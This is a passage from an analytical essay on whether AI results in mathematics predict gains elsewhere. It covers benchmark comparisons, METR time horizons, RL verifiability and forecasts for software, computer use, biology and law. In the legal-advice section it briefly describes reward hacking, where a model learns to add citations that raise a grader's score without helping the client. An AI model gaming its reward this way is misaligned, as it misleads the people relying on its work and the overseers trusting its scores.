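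| Expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | – | 65.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| Interactive puzzles: ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | 7.8 | – | – | 30.2 |

Astra scored near the maximum in mathematics and has the highest score in most of the other rows, as expected if a common factor affects all the scores. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, it scored lower than all three Claude models with a listed result, including Opus 5, which has the lowest mathematics score in the table.

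The most striking contrast is between Opus 5 and Sol. Sol leads by about ten points in mathematics, while Opus 5 leads on all three coding tests, computer use, scientific work and the puzzles. The mathematics scores appear to be out of 41 problems, so Sol's lead may be only about four. Even so, someone who chose between them by mathematics score would get the weaker model for most of the other work in the table.

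Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had the same score on FrontierMath, but Fable 5.1 scored 11 points higher on Terminal-Bench, 31 points higher on scientific work, and slightly lower on the other two coding tests. A forecaster could not have predicted these differences from the FrontierMath scores alone.

Across these five models, mathematics scores have a rank correlation of 0.62 with Terminal-Bench scores and 0.05 with scores on each of the other two coding tests, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and their scores on the latter two tests are close together. Still, one would expect low correlations among models of similar age and scale.

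OpenAI chose the tests in its table, and the scores depend on both that choice and the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the neutral harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The lower score is a fairer comparison with other developers' models, and it is still a very large advance on Sol's.

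Astra and Fable 5.1 also score closer together in independent testing than the mathematics row might suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both models 53 on its Intelligence Index, six points above Sol, and ranked them equal on its index of coding agents. On an earlier edition of the Intelligence Index, which OpenAI includes in its announcement, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, and Astra led Sol by only 0.3 points. The models were the same, so the change presumably comes from the selection of tests or the way Artificial Analysis ran them.

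Both companies had released newer models by mid-November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives launch figures for Claude Fable 5.2. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, it scored 69.9 per cent, compared with 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Carbon led with 53.9, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4 and Astra with 41.4. Fable 5.2 led by much more on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, scoring 64.9 per cent, compared with 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1.

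Fable 5.2's skill with robots reportedly extends to tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If so, some skill carried over from other training, but without details of that training, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether mathematics contributed.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science. It also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's score covers 122 tasks and Anthropic's covers 113. Developers' figures can also differ for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science in OpenAI's September table and 68.1 per cent in the figures from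 Anthropic's launch, so a lead of three or four points between companies may mean very little.

### Time horizons in different fields

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, because 60 per cent on a hard test may take more skill than 90 per cent on an easy one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a common unit called the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared horizons across nine benchmarks.

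METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder. On its own software tasks, each doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by roughly 1.8, so a model with a horizon of one hour would complete about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks. METR assumed the same relationship for the many leaderboards that publish only an overall score. It left video questions out of the main comparison because the length of a video hardly affected how well models did.

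The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in competition mathematics, science questions and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. This is consistent with the growth rate, since a fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, which would take just under two years at four months each.

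The horizon on mock AIME problems doubled about every three months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every twenty months. If those rates held for two years, the first would grow about 256-fold and the second a little more than twofold. Tesla's software is not a general-purpose language model, so this comparison is between fields and doesn't show whether one model's skills rise together.

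Transfer could explain the similar growth in mathematics, software and computer use, but rising investment in all three would also produce it. METR also notes that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with RL. The comparison mostly left out the key skills of management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. These omissions probably make progress look more uniform than it is.

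In January, METR (2026) revised the tasks it uses to measure software skills and found the same long-run doubling time as before, about seven months since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* again reports similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Computer use has clearly advanced since 2025, as the OSWorld 2.0 scores of around 70 per cent suggest, but converting those scores into horizons requires knowing how long people need for the tasks.

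### Why specialised provers are missing

AlphaProof appears in none of these analyses. It works only in Lean, so it would have no score on most of the benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI, and warns that highly specialised models may get a low one despite being very capable in their own field. Zhu required scores on at least eight benchmarks. These rules make sense for measuring general capability, but they mean that all the correlations describe general-purpose models, which their developers set out to make good at many things.

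Adding provers would make the correlation much weaker. If a thirteenth model in the invented example scored 65 in mathematics, as high as any of the others, and zero in Icelandic, the correlation between the two skills would fall from 0.91 to 0.51.

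## Using results in mathematics to forecast other capabilities

When OpenAI announced results on ten open mathematics problems in August 2026, some commentators took them as a sign of what AI would do in other fields. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi, collected the reactions. The journalist Kevin Roose wrote that almost nobody was considering the possibility that models would go through every discipline as they were going through mathematics. Nabeel Qureshi argued that sceptics now need a strong case for why other knowledge work would be harder for AI than mathematics and cybersecurity.

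Forecasts based on results in mathematics depend on two questions that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Beyond mathematics and coding, where else can a program grade answers to hard problems? And how much do gains in those areas improve performance on other tasks? Forecasters usually rely on one of three rules of thumb. They expect progress where answers are easy to check, treat longer reasoning in mathematics as a sign that models will manage longer tasks in every field, or assume that models generalise badly and need separate training in each field.

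### Progress where answers are easy to check

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argues in *Verifiability* that anyone forecasting the effect of 1980s computers on jobs should have asked whether a programmer could write a task down as exact steps, as with bookkeeping. For AI trained with RL, he thinks the better question is whether a model can practise the task. This requires that the model can start afresh and make many attempts, and that an automatic process can reward each one. Otherwise, developers have to hope that skill generalises from other tasks or fall back on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker.

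Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a longer list of conditions. (He is a different person from Alex Wei of OpenAI's IMO team.) A task suits RL if

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality
- the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

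He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

An answer key makes a competition problem easier to check, and a test suite does the same for a program. Developers can therefore make more fields checkable by spending money on this kind of preparation. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business of building RL tasks for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, 5,000 tasks, as many as Yin and colleagues used in each of their runs, would cost between $1 million and $10 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

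The historical evidence for this rule is weakened by how benchmarks are selected. Jason Wei says that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but also that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record contains few tasks that could have counted against the rule. Epoch AI offers a better comparison. It considers tests that are short, text-only and easy to grade to be largely saturated, while tests that lack any one of these features are far from saturated. Easy grading therefore matters, but a test can stay hard for other reasons, such as requiring a model to understand pictures or work for a long time.

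An easy check is also not enough by itself, because RL needs some successes to learn from. Lean can check a proof of an Erdős problem automatically, yet DeepMind's full agent failed on 344 of the 353 problems it tried. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a new training task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 128 has only a 1.3 per cent chance of containing a success.

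### Longer reasoning and longer work

OpenAI's IMO team measured progress by how long a strong human solver would need. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei compared the hour and a half available for each IMO problem with about 1,500 hours for a piece of research. His colleague Noam Brown said the team's methods for thinking longer, working in parallel and handling hard-to-verify answers were general. OpenAI had already used them in other systems or planned to.

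The argument for forecasting progress in other fields from results in mathematics is that they share obstacles. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quotes, listed the obstacles to AI doing good independent research in mathematics: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of them also kept AI from doing other jobs. If so, a model that can work on a proof for days without losing track has overcome an obstacle that also matters in programming or accounting. But its success would be much weaker evidence that AI can handle unclear rewards, because a mathematician can usually tell whether a proof works, whereas a manager may not know for years whether a strategy worked.

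The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked the team whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alex Wei replied that they had focused on general techniques for RL, which they hoped would improve OpenAI's models in other domains. Noam Brown said that the next step was to incorporate the work into those models, which would take time. Both were describing transfer of the method, and neither claimed that learning to write proofs had already made this model better at anything else.

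An hour of mathematics also differs from an hour of most other work. A mathematics problem stays the same while a model thinks, and a false start wastes only time and computing power. In an office, a task of the same length may involve waiting for a colleague, using records that change during the day and sending emails that nobody can take back. Longer tasks also slow down research on the models because, as Noam Brown pointed out, if a model thinks for a month, each test of it takes a month.

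### Poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, is more doubtful about how far skills transfer. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that did so well on hard tests had so little economic effect. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

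Sutskever suspects that part of the answer is how developers choose RL tasks. They want good scores when they release a model, so they take inspiration for the tasks from the tests. If the resulting skill doesn't transfer far beyond the training tasks, scores will rise faster than usefulness. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first.

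For forecasters, a high score is therefore better evidence of broad ability when it took less preparation. Jerry Tworek said that OpenAI's 2025 model had little training specific to the IMO, which would make its result there stronger evidence, though its other training in mathematics is unknown.

Sutskever's comparison with people is about their ability to learn a new field from little practice. His example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Experiments on people have found little far transfer, so he can't mean that studying algebra makes a person better at law. If models are not good at learning from little practice, developers will have to supply a great deal of training in every field they care about.

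Developers seem to train models for each field separately. Barber and Denain found that companies build or buy separate environments for coding, for operating websites and for office work such as filing expense reports. One founder told them that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. This founder sells training environments, and so would benefit if each field needed its own. But Hu also found inconsistent transfer after training models on single domains.

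### What happened after July 2025

Progress in mathematics was faster than OpenAI's team expected. In 2025 Alex Wei called the gap between competition problems and research "very intimidating" and thought the Millennium Prize problems were still very far away. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture ten months after the IMO, and four months later it claimed to have solved a Millennium problem.

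These results do not establish that task length increased a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so task length would have had to double every month for ten months, whereas METR found doubling times of two to six months for mathematics, science questions and software in 2025. METR's horizons also measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while announcements report only successes. A model can solve a few problems that researchers had failed to solve for years and still fail on most problems of that length, as DeepMind's agent did with the Erdős problems.

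The best evidence that the method transfers is still Tworek's statement that one RL system produced the IMO model, the ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's entry in a programming contest. But this is one employee's remark on social media, without a supporting technical report, and all three kinds of task have gradable outcomes. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, Tworek promised a much better version of the IMO model and said it would fix "just some" of the limitations of current language models.

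The same article classes the IMO as a clearly verifiable task, while OpenAI's team called it hard to verify. Proofs in prose are slow to mark, but mathematicians agree closely on what makes one valid. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) considers this the most interesting part of the result. The models had one submission per problem, and their five solutions contained no logical gaps. That is encouraging for other fields where experts can recognise a good answer but take time to do so, though it is little evidence about fields where experts disagree.

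The best model in mathematics was not the best in software, although these should be among the easiest fields to link. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's capabilities index. On the software version, Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. That three-point gap is small. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, it would raise a score from 50 to 57 per cent.

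The signs against broad transfer within a model come mainly from research work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Both models are strong in mathematics, as Opus 4.8's results on the OEIS conjectures and Sol's on the 2026 IMO problems show.

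Two case studies can show that skill with precise problems does not guarantee good open-ended research, but not how often such research fails. They also do not compare the same model with and without its mathematics training, so the agents might have done even worse without it.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's own figures as showing flat performance on real research tasks in a year when the company's results in mathematics improved enormously. A flat trend is more relevant to transfer than a single low score because it tracks change over time. But this is one commentator's interpretation of one company's tasks, and performance on them may be limited by things that better reasoning doesn't help with, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

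On this record, checkability is the best of the three guides to where developers can make progress next. The task-length argument did well within mathematics, and its claim that the methods are general has some support. Sutskever's view fits the research results and developers' spending on separate environments. None of the three shows how much to raise a forecast for another field, such as medicine, when a model proves a theorem.

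### Reading a new result in mathematics

A forecaster can still learn from such a result by asking a series of questions, starting with what kind of system the developer trained. It may be a specialised prover, a general-purpose model with extra training for the problems in question, or a model that ordinary customers will get unchanged. OpenAI described the system behind the August 2026 results as an internal version of Astra, its next major model, so it was general-purpose, but the company did not say how much mathematics training it had received.

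OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Zvi quotes Noam Brown's admission that the company had tried other major problems without success, so the figure probably leaves out the cost of those attempts. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote Lean versions. A fixed list of problems makes such claims easier to judge. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, announced in September 2026, has 68 open problems, and every system gets the same limited budget.

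Forecasters can also check whether the ability is new. According to Zvi, both Sol and Fable later proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. It helped that someone now knew the question was within reach, but older models may have been capable of more than anyone had asked of them. Similarly, the gold medals at the 2025 IMO showed better reliability but no ability to solve harder problems. On a difficulty scale used by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, the five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI had set out before the competition what different results would mean, which makes it harder to read significance into whatever happens.

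The forecaster should then decide which kind of transfer the forecast depends on. "This model will give good legal advice" depends on transfer within the model. "Some developer will have a model that gives good legal advice in two years" may require only that the training method works in law, because developers have time to train another model. To claim that a high mathematics score identifies the best model for legal work, the forecaster needs evidence that mathematics scores correlate with legal performance among models of similar age.

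Whether the method transfers depends on the target field. Jason Wei's five conditions are a good checklist for the verifier and the speed of feedback. A forecaster should also ask whether there are enough realistic tasks, whether the model's training data includes much about the field, and whether the model already succeeds often enough to receive rewards during RL.

The last step is to name the evidence in the target field that would confirm the forecast, preferably before looking for it. The best evidence is a test that the developer did not prepare for, given to the old and new models with the same tools and budget.

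How far to change a forecast follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the forecast is true) / P(result if it is false).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If a result in mathematics is three times as likely if the forecast comes true as if it does not, a forecast of 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) rises to 75 per cent (3 to 1). If the result is equally likely either way, the forecast does not change.

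Suppose a developer announces solutions to ten more well-known open problems, with proofs in Lean, at modest cost and with an honest count of its failures. The table applies the procedure to four forecasts for the following year, each starting at 50 per cent. The ratios used are judgements, because nobody has estimated them from data, and the bracketed ranges show how much reasonable judgements might differ.

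| Forecast | If a general-purpose model solved the problems | If a specialised prover did |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software: some system settles 80% of the 2,000 Rust statements on which EasyProver proved 53% | 75% (67–83) | 67% (55–75) |
| Computer use: the best score on OSWorld 2.0 rises by ten points | 56% (50–62) | 50% |
| Laboratory biology: in a controlled trial, experiments planned by AI succeed more often than those planned by scientists | 52% (50–55) | 50% |
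| Legal advice: lawyers judging blind rate AI advice to real clients as highly as a colleague's | 52% (47–60) | 50% |

### Verified software

Verified software uses the same verifier as the proofs in the announcement, and it has plenty of tasks and quick feedback. A model that can divide a hard theorem into lemmas and recover from failed attempts can use both skills on a program. The forecast for verified software should therefore rise a good deal, and the direction of that change is about as certain as forecasts get.

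The size of the rise is less certain, because provers trained on mathematics have had mixed results on software. A fair test would use programs that the developer has never seen and set a fixed time limit.

Confidence in the larger claim that software will soon contain few bugs should rise much less. Someone still has to specify what a program should do, and the audit by Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in half of one benchmark's specifications. To support this claim, developers would need to show that engineers found fewer faults in working systems after adopting the proofs.

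### Computer use

A program can often check the outcome of a task on a computer, such as whether the right expense report is now in the system. To let models practise safely, developers build copies of websites and applications. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a good copy of something as complex as Slack. One researcher warned them that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful. Computer tasks therefore have a verifier and data, but these cost more than in mathematics, and each attempt takes longer because the model must click through screens.

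Training an agent to use one set of tools only partly prepares it to use another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that RL improved agents on hard tasks in the environment where they were trained, but that differences between interfaces limited transfer to unfamiliar environments. Direct practice can improve performance quickly. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support company, and its success rate on new tasks rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent after one pass through the training tasks.

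These findings suggest that spending on realistic environments predicts progress in computer use better than mathematics results do. A mathematics result still justifies raising the forecast for computer use slightly, with moderate confidence, because planning and recovering from mistakes are useful in both fields. But some of the skill does not carry over. In the first problem of the 2025 IMO, a person can see at a glance that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. Algebra can make up for that weakness in a proof, but it may not help an agent find a button in a screenshot.

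Success on applications that the developer had not copied for training would be good evidence for the forecast. Even then, a capable agent may not be allowed to do the work. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

### Laboratory biology

Biology involves both desk work and lab work. The desk work, such as reading papers, designing experiments and analysing data, resembles tasks that models are already trained on, and Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Better mathematical reasoning should help with some of this work, particularly statistics. In the lab, a model needs robots or people to carry out the experiments. When Huang asked whether the Physics Olympiad would be harder than the IMO, Alex Wei said it definitely would, because it has an experimental section.

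Slow feedback is the main obstacle to using the same training method. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps, with 8,192 attempts at each step. If checking each step's attempts took one minute, the checks would add a little over three hours to the run. If the checks were experiments that took three days, they would add 600 days, even in a laboratory that could run 8,192 experiments at once. Simulations are faster but only help if they predict what real cells do. Experimental results are also noisy, so a good plan can fail and a bad one can appear to succeed.

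The forecast in the table should hardly change, and this conclusion is fairly secure over a period as short as a year. A separate forecast about analysing existing biological data could rise about as much as the one for computer use, though this is less certain. The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned experiments to be planned by AI or by humans, without the people running them knowing which.

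### Legal advice

A program can easily check some legal work, such as whether a cited case exists, a quotation is accurate or a deadline is correct. It is much harder to judge whether advice was good, because competent lawyers disagree, a case may take years, and a client can lose after excellent advice. At fifteen minutes per answer, a lawyer would need about 400,000 hours, or some 200 working years, to judge 1.6 million answers, the number of attempts in the training run by Cheng and colleagues.

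Developers can have another language model grade the work against criteria that lawyers wrote in advance. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Will Brown, 2026) discusses this approach and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. For instance, if the criteria reward citing relevant cases, a model may learn to add citations that raise its score without helping the client.

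Mathematics training could even make a model worse at legal work. Clients often leave out a fact that decides the case, and a good lawyer asks for it. Competition problems, by contrast, contain all the information needed to solve them, and Shi and colleagues found that models trained on such problems became much less willing to say "I don't know". OpenAI's IMO model is a more hopeful example. After a great deal of computation on Problem 6, it gave no answer rather than making one up. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would be as careful with an incomplete legal question.

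The forecast should therefore rise very slightly, with low confidence even about the direction. To test it, researchers could give lawyers a mix of human and AI advice on real clients' questions, including some that nobody could answer without more information.

### The same result from a specialised prover

If a specialised prover had solved the same ten problems, with the same proofs checked in Lean, the forecasts for three of the four cases (computer use, laboratory biology and legal advice) should stay at 50 per cent. A prover like AlphaProof cannot read an email or a contract, so it cannot apply its mathematical skill in those fields. Its training method would not carry over either, because it depends on exact checks of every step, which those fields lack.

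Verified software is different because a prover can attempt theorems about programs, and Li and colleagues have already adapted provers' methods to such theorems. A prover's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a developer could build a strong system for verifying software, but weaker evidence that the same prover would do this well without changes.

The general-purpose model's result has wider implications, but they depend on how much the model was trained on similar problems. If it was trained on them for thousands of hours, it would be closer to Sutskever's first student, and the forecasts for the other three fields should be closer to those in the prover's column.

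Many future announcements will involve both general-purpose models and systems trained for mathematics. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that a general-purpose AI could work with a narrower one for formal mathematics, and that the combination might be better than either alone. When a developer reports a result from such a combination, the most useful extra figure is the general-purpose model's score without the prover. DeepMind reported this score for AlphaProof Nexus.
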